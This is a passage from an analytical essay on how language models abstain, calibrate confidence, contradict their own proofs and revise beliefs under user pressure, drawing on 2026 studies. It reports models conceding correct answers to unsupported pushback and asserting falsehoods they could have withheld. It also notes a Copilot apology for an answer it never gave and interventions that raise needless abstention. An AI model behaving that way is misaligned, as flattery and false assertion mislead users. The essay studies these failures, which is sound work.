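| Model | Right with no way to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
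| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38.6% |

By the threshold rule, Gemma's threshold of 38.6% would suit a test that deducts about 0.63 points for an error, and GPT-4o's 77% would suit one that deducts about 3.3. These thresholds also reflect the prompt, which included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

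The models were poor at choosing which questions to decline. Gemma declined more than a quarter of them, but the share of its answers that were right rose only from 55% to 57%. For GPT-4o, that share rose from 64% to 69%. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 23 fewer wrong answers, but also about 34 fewer right ones.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated how its internal activity differed between confident and hesitant answers. Adding or subtracting this difference while Gemma answered new questions moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. They conclude that confidence causes abstention. The link is partly true by definition, because they counted a low probability for the fifth option as confidence, and Gemma abstained exactly when that option was the most probable.

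In the same experiment, as the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Gemma could abstain, but its confidence gave it little basis for choosing which questions to decline. This makes it harder to blame Gemma for any one wrong answer than its ability to abstain would suggest.

### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but none followed it precisely. By the fitted rule for GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstains half the time is

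T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, T is about 46%. If the prompt sets the threshold at 65%, GPT-4o should answer, but according to the rule it abstains nearly two times in three. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have a multiplier of 1 and subtract nothing. DeepSeek's multiplier was 1.05, Qwen's 1.49 and Gemma's 0.66. A stricter threshold also bought GPT-4o little accuracy, since each increase of 10 points made its answers only about 1.1 points more accurate.

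Gemma nearly ignored the original instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. But 13 of 20 paraphrases tried afterward made it abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%, so Gemma had an ability to abstain that it wasn't using. The reported results for Gemma come from the paraphrase that produced the most abstentions at that threshold, so they show what it can do rather than its usual behavior.

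### Strengthening the parts that favor abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), with 3 to 14 billion weights each. They used three sets of 1,000 questions, which mixed answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that didn't contain the answer.

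Their main measure compares the scores of possible first tokens:

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

A margin of zero or more favors answering. The margin's sign matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases. "False commitment" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the margin favors answering, and "false abstention" is the share of answerable questions on which it favors abstaining.

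The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Nguyen and colleagues traced it to typically about 5% of the model parts they examined. Parts that favor answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining acted later and were often too weak to outweigh them.

They then multiplied the output of the abstention-favoring parts by up to three. Averaged over the models, false commitment fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but false abstention rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. All ten models showed this pattern. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, the share of wrong decisions would barely change, from 30.8% to 30.6%. The intervention made the models more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Even multiplying by up to 1,000 did not eliminate false commitment.

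Reading these parts worked better than strengthening them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from the parts' activity whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and false abstention fell to 12.7%. A network that read the same number of randomly chosen parts did barely better than the models themselves. The models therefore contained information about when to answer that they didn't fully use. But the network learned from labeled examples, so its success shows that a developer could have built a tool to use this information. It doesn't prove that any prompt would have made the models use it.

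These results do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A model might be good at noticing that a passage never mentions a date but bad at noticing that it has misremembered a birthday.

### Changing abstention by prompt alone

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt in *I-CALM*. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it how many points each outcome was worth, and listed five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 70% (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4).

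After every abstention, the researchers asked the model for a best guess so they could calculate what share of its errors it had withheld. The main test used PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. The table converts the test's results into answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Wrong answers, plain prompt → I-CALM | Right answers, plain prompt → I-CALM | Share of errors withheld with I-CALM |
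|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52 → 20 | 45 → 36 | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 → 23 | 56 → 48 | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 → 23 | 31 → 22 | 68.5% |

Unlike the intervention on the circuit, the prompt removed far more wrong answers than right ones. In further tests on 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt was best in 14 at getting models to abstain on the questions they would have answered wrongly. A shorter prompt that only told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain was much less reliable. With it, Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions.

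This is the clearest evidence among these studies that models could have withheld many of their wrong answers, because the weights stayed the same and the prompt gave no hint about which questions to decline. If we judge models by what they could have done, we can fault GPT-5 mini for many of the 32 errors per 100 questions that disappeared, but less easily for the 20 that remained, since the same prompt did not get it to decline those questions.

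However, the models did not weigh the points the way that would maximize their scores. In another test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, so answering was worthwhile only above about 99.4% confidence. GPT-5 mini withheld 47.4% of its errors, compared with 48.1% before. A user who explains that a mistake would be disastrous therefore cannot count on a more careful answer. Under the original scoring, all three models in the table would also have scored higher by never answering, which earns 0.4 points per question. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21.

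### Training a model to abstain, or checking its answers

A developer can train the model itself to abstain, or add a separate component that decides which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches in Qwen3-14B. The test used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, which resembled the training questions, and 500 from another dataset, NQ-Open.

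For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and penalize wrong ones, in four variants with three runs each. For the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained an adapted copy of it as a selector, using 8,000 sample answers marked right or wrong. The software showed an answer only if the selector's estimate of the probability that it was right was above a threshold t. Right answers scored 1 − t, wrong ones −t and abstentions 0. The table averages results for thresholds of 65% and 85%.

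| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Model trained to abstain, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own check, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
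| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | None | 0 | 0% | None | 0 |

The percentages of wrong answers are shares of the questions answered. For the "own check", the researchers asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the resulting probability on separate questions. On TriviaQA this check had an AUROC of 0.779, so the original weights contained useful information about whether an answer was wrong. The selector had an AUROC of 0.852. It answered more questions than the calibrated check and got a smaller share of them wrong, and the improvement appeared in all three training runs. Differences between the four ways of training the model to abstain were inconclusive.

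On NQ-Open, no method beat abstaining on every question. The calibrated check's AUROC fell to 0.648, and an adjustment learned on TriviaQA did not carry over. The grading software marked some correct answers wrong because it accepted only listed answers. A partial review found 40 such mistakes in a sample of 150, but correcting those grades did not give the selector a clearly positive score on NQ-Open. A company that tests its warning on one kind of question cannot assume that the warning will work on another.

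The selector's success is mainly a reason to fault developers who don't add one, because the original model could not have arranged the extra training or the second step after each answer.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of the four studies tested the strongest models of 2026. Reading or altering a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, so that research used open models, most of them small. Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations in which frontier models also abstained unreliably, and their separate network still helped models with 27 and 35 billion weights. These findings make it plausible that the problem persists in larger models, but they don't establish how large it is in a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

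The tasks in these studies also differ from most real use. Kumaran and colleagues had the models pick a number without writing out any reasoning, and Zong and colleagues used questions with one short answer. A medical explanation or a legal summary may contain dozens of claims, only a few of them doubtful, and declining the whole request would be a poor response. The studies don't show whether a model can identify the doubtful claims in a longer answer.

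### Errors that come without warning

The most usable warnings come when a model lacks a fact and its guesses vary, as DeepSeek's did for Adam Kalai's birthday. Two random dates match only once in 365 times. Consistent with this, Zong and colleagues found that their prompt reduced errors more on obscure facts than on well-known ones. A model's internal state also often shows when a question is unanswerable, though the model may answer anyway. In either case, it is fair to criticize a false assertion that an ordinary prompt would have prevented.

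Models can pick up popular misconceptions from their training text and repeat them consistently. Terven and colleagues point out that systematic errors can escape methods that look for disagreement between answers. If a model gives the same wrong attribution for a famous quotation 95% of the time, two attempts will agree on it about 90% of the time (0.95²), so comparing them will usually miss the error. The wrong answer will also have a high probability, and asking the model how sure it is may only produce the same misconception again.

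Such an error still violates the standard of truth. But if every sign available to the model indicated that its answer was right, then, judged by its options, the model did nothing wrong by answering. In that case, the argument from "ought implies can" excuses the false assertion as well as the ignorance. It does not excuse a developer who found the misconception in testing and released the model without correcting it.

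Outdated facts may belong with the consistent errors. A model trained on years of text in which Maduro is president could be highly confident that he still is, and its weights would not record when that stopped being true. Still, GPT-5.1 did not need low confidence in what it had learned about Venezuela to be cautious, because a question about a recent event is itself a reason to doubt an answer based on old data.

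## How far standards for people who revise their beliefs apply to models

Someone who missed the news of Maduro's capture can read about it, accept it, and still know it a week later. A language model can accept the same news report in one conversation and repeat the old answer in the next. Most standards for believers take it for granted that the believer carries on from one day to the next. They combine three demands:

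- **Consistency:** don't assert things that contradict each other.
- **Responsiveness:** change your mind when good evidence arrives, but not merely because someone insists.
- **Retention:** keep the correction afterwards.

A model may be able to meet one of these demands and not another.

### One dosage error, two days

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, split into two equal doses. A 20 kg child should get 200 mg a day, or 100 mg twice a day. A doctor and a model each state this rule correctly but recommend 200 mg twice a day, because they mistake the daily total for a single dose. A pharmacist points out the mistake, and both correct it. The next day a nurse asks about a 30 kg child. The doctor correctly recommends 150 mg twice a day. The model, in a new conversation, states the rule but recommends 300 mg twice a day.

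| Demand | The doctor | The model, with fixed weights and no memory feature |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Could have met it by checking the dose against the rule | Could have met it in the same way, if it can do the arithmetic |
| Responsiveness | Met it when the pharmacist objected | Met it when the pharmacist objected |
| Retention | Met it | Could meet it only until the first conversation ended |

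A doctor who repeated the error after a warning would look much worse the second time. The model had no warning in its context when the nurse asked, so its second error is no worse than its first. But its inability to remember the pharmacist doesn't excuse the wrong dose, because it could have found the right one by applying the rule it had just stated. If the pharmacist reported the error and the hospital left the chatbot as it was, however, the hospital did ignore a warning.

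### The commitments that an answer creates

An error in formal logic closely parallels the dosage error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write 300 proofs in a simple notation that software can check. At one point GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". When the researchers asked separately whether A15 follows, it answered no and gave the obvious counterexample, in which A16 is true and A15 is false.

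Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine leading models, taking one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error. When asked about these steps separately, every model rejected all of its own, and on average rated the questions between trivial and easy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that people seldom behave like this. A competent mathematician would not make such blunders, and a beginner who made them would usually also get the separate question wrong.

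They argue that an answer creates obligations. Anyone who says that Paris is the capital of France must also accept that Paris is in France, and anyone who offers a proof must accept each of its steps. Their "epistemic stability index" (ESI) measures how well a model honors such obligations. If x is the share of its proofs that contradict its separate judgments, then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5x)/log 6

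A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and one that contradicts itself in every proof scores 0. The table gives results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Proofs that contradict its own judgments | ESI | Logical errors per 100 lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 300 (54%) | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 160 (53%) | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 (30%) | 0.48 | 3.2 |
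| Grok 4 | 82 (27%) | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| o3 | 79 (26%) | 0.53 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 (19%) | 0.62 | 0.9 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou read GPT-5.2's score as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgments, but the actual figure is 19%, because the logarithm in the score exaggerates small shares. The index also favors models that return empty proofs, which have no steps to contradict. o3 often did this, so it scores slightly above Grok 4 although it made more than twice as many errors per line.

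A high score doesn't require good logic either. A model that accepted the inference from "A16 or A15" to A15 in every context would be perfectly stable and always wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept this and note that an unstable model has knowledge that a later check could use. GPT-5.2's contradiction therefore counts against it more than a stable mistake would in judging fault. The weights that produced the bad step also contained what was needed to reject it, which suggests that the model had an ability it didn't use.

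### People who keep believing what they know is false

People often fail to revise a belief even when they have heard the correction and remember it, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, participants who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs.

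Retracted information can also keep affecting people's inferences, which is known as the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still brought up the paint or the gas when they explained the fire.

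People criticize one another for failing to revise their beliefs, and one possible justification is that the person could have done better. Johnson and Seifert found that a retracted story about the cause of a fire had less influence when the correction supplied another cause. So at least some of their participants could revise with better help, much as some models fix an error once someone adds the word "Wait".

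Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, offers a justification that doesn't depend on choosing what to believe. In one example, Tia draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and becomes confident that the last one is black. Ham draws the same 99 balls but becomes confident only because someone hits him on the head with a hammer. Neither chose the belief, but Tia already took a run of black balls as a sign that the next would be black, and this guided her from what she saw to what she concluded. Kearl counts that guidance as a kind of control and thinks it leaves room for responsibility. Ham had no such control because the belief merely happened to him.

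Kearl's account is about mental states, which models may not have. The contrast between Tia and Ham can still be used to test behavior, because researchers can vary the evidence and the pressure separately. If a model's answers follow the evidence, it makes sense to hold it to the demand for responsiveness. If they change whenever a user objects, its revisions are more like Ham's, even when they happen to be right.

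### Giving up right answers

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adopts a user's view because the user holds it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. After each first answer, a scripted user pushed one alternative three times. When a question had a known answer, the alternative was always wrong. The table shows how often the models ended up endorsing the alternative, excluding conversations where they endorsed it from the start.

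| Subject | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Exact values that nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The two kinds of puzzle question used the same puzzles and clues, so the difference between them comes from how hard the user's claim was to check. When the claim was harder to check, the models gave in 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time if they could not. So in most of these concessions, the model was not abandoning something it knew. A person who can't solve a puzzle might also defer to someone who sounds sure. But it is fair to criticize a model for endorsing the new answer as if it had checked it.

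Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as much reasoning as their settings allowed. Neither adopted a wrong answer in any of nearly 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations. The result leaves out some of the hardest problems because Claude's replies on 14 items exceeded the length limit. Even so, it suggests that developers or users who could switch reasoning on could have avoided much of the yielding on hard problems.

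The kind of pressure made little difference. Repeating the wrong answer got models to concede 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for bad arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Most concessions came right after the first push. In another experiment, described in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), even asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although the question gives a model no information about the subject.

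### Clinging to wrong answers

On questions with a known answer, Yang and colleagues' measure would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its mind. Responsiveness also involves correcting errors, so a fair test has to count those corrections too. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right after a user says "You are wrong!".

| Model | Right before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after |
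|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |

The user offered no evidence in either case. Claude abandoned over 70% of its right answers, so its 11 corrections hardly show that it can tell when it is wrong. Gemini's 11 corrections aren't much better evidence, since it also abandoned 14 right answers.

Firmness can also come with less openness to correction. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but also had the lowest rate of correction. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and corrected more of its errors. Resisting false claims and correcting errors, which are both demands on a responsive model, therefore don't have to conflict as much as they do in Gemini.

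*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does when evidence and user pressure favor different answers. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then added a passage that supported a second answer and a user who insisted on a third. Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage in 44.0% of cases and the user in 22.5%. In the remaining third, it kept its original answer or gave a different one.

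They also had the model identify, in a separate step, which words in the prompt were pressure and which were relevant information. Software then reduced the influence of the pressure words and increased that of the informative ones while the model answered. With this change, the model followed the passage in 58.2% of cases and the user in 5.5%. The model could evidently tell pressure from information to a useful degree, but had not made full use of the difference. Like Tsui's changes to models' internal numbers, though, this mainly shows what a developer could do.

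Treating the passage as the right guide is a problem. The researchers made the passages in these tests false on purpose, for example by swapping one name for another, and counted a model that kept the true answer as "stubborn". The sentence Earp pasted in about Machado's Nobel Prize, however, was true, and ChatGPT was wrong to reject it. From the text alone, a doctored passage and a surprising piece of real news can look the same, so no model without a way to check could accept all the real ones and reject all the doctored ones. A model can still weigh how likely the source is to be right, and say that the passage conflicts with its training data. ChatGPT did neither when it told Earp that the newspaper should issue a correction.

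A model may sometimes stick to a wrong answer because its internal state strongly favors that answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that small open models tended to retract a wrong answer only when their internal activity did not mark it as true. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B stopped writing straight after its answer in 74% of cases. When the researchers shifted its internal activity toward disbelief, that fell to 0.2%, and the model added details that often led it to challenge the answer. If larger models work the same way, a model's confidence in a misconception makes the error hard both to notice and to correct.

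### Getting lost over many turns

Revision also matters when nobody has made a mistake, because users often reveal what they want bit by bit. Suppose a user asks how long Jay will take to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour. Three hours is a sensible answer. If the user then adds that two melt every 15 minutes, the answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 an hour.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks into pieces like these and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. Models that got all the pieces in a single list kept 95.1% of their performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that first attempt.

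Laban and Hayashi ran each model on each task ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability by a model's score in its best runs and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. So most of the decline came from models that could do the task over several turns but did not do it reliably.

Restating the task helped only partly. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces of the task arrived one at a time, 76.6 when a final message then repeated them all, and 90.9 when they came in a single list at the start. The model had all the information with either the final message or the single list, but the final message came after a conversation that included the model's own earlier attempts.

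A successor study, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of those attempts directly. It replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a clear right or wrong outcome, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 successes across 1,924 conversations. Making the placeholder as long as the original replies gave almost the same result, which rules out the shorter context as the explanation.

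Some of the rescued conversations might have succeeded on a second try without the edit. When Li and colleagues repeated a selection of their single-reply edits, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The results still resemble the warehouse experiment in that a superseded statement remains available and can influence what comes next. People can't erase their memory of such a statement, but a model's user can leave it out by starting a new conversation. This may also lose useful work from earlier replies.

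Newer models have the same problem. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 when the task arrived in pieces, and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. But fixed weights don't make this loss inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search for documents and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a breakdown between user and model, not to a lack of capability in the models, which fits the small drop in ability. Their explanation doesn't make the user responsible, though, because most people give details as they come up.

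In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on the next ones. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation itself may not explain the whole drop. A hospital that tested a chatbot only on first questions would still overestimate how well it answers patients.

### Keeping a correction until the next day

Several methods can carry a correction from one conversation to another, and each has a weakness that the dosage example brings out.

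A memory feature could save notes from the first chat and help the pharmacist if he asked about the drug again, but those notes normally wouldn't help the nurse, who has her own account. A company could let all users share one memory, but then a single mistaken or malicious user could introduce a wrong dose for everybody. It would be safer for the hospital to add an instruction to the system prompt to check each dose against the daily total. Anthropic used the same method when it put a notice about its suspended models into Claude's prompt.

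Deleting an error from stored text may not stop a model from repeating it. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote news articles based on earlier articles and a packet of source material. The researchers removed a false detail from the earlier articles, but it was still in the packet, where models could pick it up again. Similarly, if a hospital deleted a wrong dose from a chatbot's notes, the chatbot could still find it in an old handbook that it searches.

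Developers can also edit the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made a small, calculated change to one layer of a model that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It is harder to also change everything that follows from the new fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to do this, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit that corrected the dose for a 20 kg child might leave the dose for a 30 kg child wrong.

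Retraining can change more of what a model does, but it takes longer and produces a new version with its own errors. In late 2026 it is still the usual way to add new knowledge to the weights of a widely used model. Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it, would come closest to what the doctor does. Its oldest known obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on new material. Users' false claims could also enter the weights, which is the same danger that shared memory poses. And a company could not be sure that the model it was selling was still the same as the one it had tested a few days earlier.

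### What it is that revises

"The model corrected itself" can mean at least four things. Most literally, it means that a conversation changed, with the wrong dose appearing earlier and the right one later. A conversation can meet the standards of consistency and responsiveness, and it can retain a correction for as long as it lasts. The nurse asked in a different conversation, which did not lose the pharmacist's correction because it never contained it.

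Someone who asks whether a model revises its beliefs might mean the character. Anthropic describes Claude as one character that appears in many conversations, and a user who comes back the next day expects to meet it again. A character can have lasting habits, such as checking a dose or conceding a mistake without fuss, but it doesn't acquire a new belief each time a user corrects it. If Claude accepts a correction about a dose in one conversation while giving the old answer in a thousand others, it is hard to say what the character believes.

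The weights last longer than any conversation and can be tested for consistent answers across contexts, as in the ESI, but they don't change while people use them. The series of models does change, since a later version may get the dose right. When the second edition of a textbook drops an error from the first, people credit the editors, who kept a list of mistakes and acted on it. The constitution's hope that Claude will learn from its mistakes is easiest to fulfill in the same way, with Anthropic keeping track of the mistakes and correcting them in later versions.

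The right reading depends on the demand. It makes sense to hold the system in a conversation to consistency and responsiveness, because the weights and the context can contain everything needed to meet those demands. For an ordinary chatbot, the company or the hospital should be responsible for retaining a correction beyond the conversation, because they received it and they control the prompts, the memory and the next version.

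A defender of the model may object that the three demands belong together, because a responsible believer is someone who meets all of them over a lifetime. Someone who accepted every correction and forgot it by morning would not count as one. That is a good reason not to call a chatbot a responsible believer, but some of the demands may still apply to it, because people also make them separately. For example, a visitor can fairly ask a man with severe amnesia not to contradict himself within a sentence, though it would be cruel to expect him to remember yesterday's correction.

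### What criticism is for

One purpose of criticism is to make a demand. "You should have checked that dose" calls on someone to recognize a standard and answer for missing it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that a chatbot can't answer for anything, so nobody can meet the demand. Even if it can, there is a problem once the conversation has ended. If the pharmacist returns the next day and reproaches the model for its mistake, the model has no record to compare with his account. It may well apologize anyway, as Copilot did for an answer it had no record of giving. A present demand, such as "Check this dose against the daily total", avoids this problem because the model can comply with it or fail to.

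Criticism can also aim to change what someone does. During a conversation this often works on models, but the wording matters. "You are wrong!" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandon more than eight right answers for each wrong one it corrected. "The rule gives a daily total, and you have treated it as a single dose" gives the model something to check, and would do less harm if the critic were mistaken. After the conversation, criticism can change conduct only if people act on it. The pharmacist can tell the hospital, which can rewrite the prompt, or the developer, which can add the case to its tests. This might improve a later version of the model even if the version that gave the wrong dose never improves.

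Dogramaci's idea that calling a belief irrational warns people not to rely on the believer applies to models with little adjustment, because a warning to others can be useful even if whatever made the mistake has no memory of it. A note saying that a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high helps people who use the scale, even though it doesn't correct the scale. In one way, the idea applies better to models than to people. If a doctor learns from a pharmacist's correction, his first error is a poor guide to what he will tell a nurse the next day. But a model with the same weights, given the same question without the correction, will probably make the same error again.

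Such a warning applies only while the model's set-up stays the same. It should include the model's version and whether the model could search, since ChatGPT went from denying Maduro's capture to reporting it within two days.
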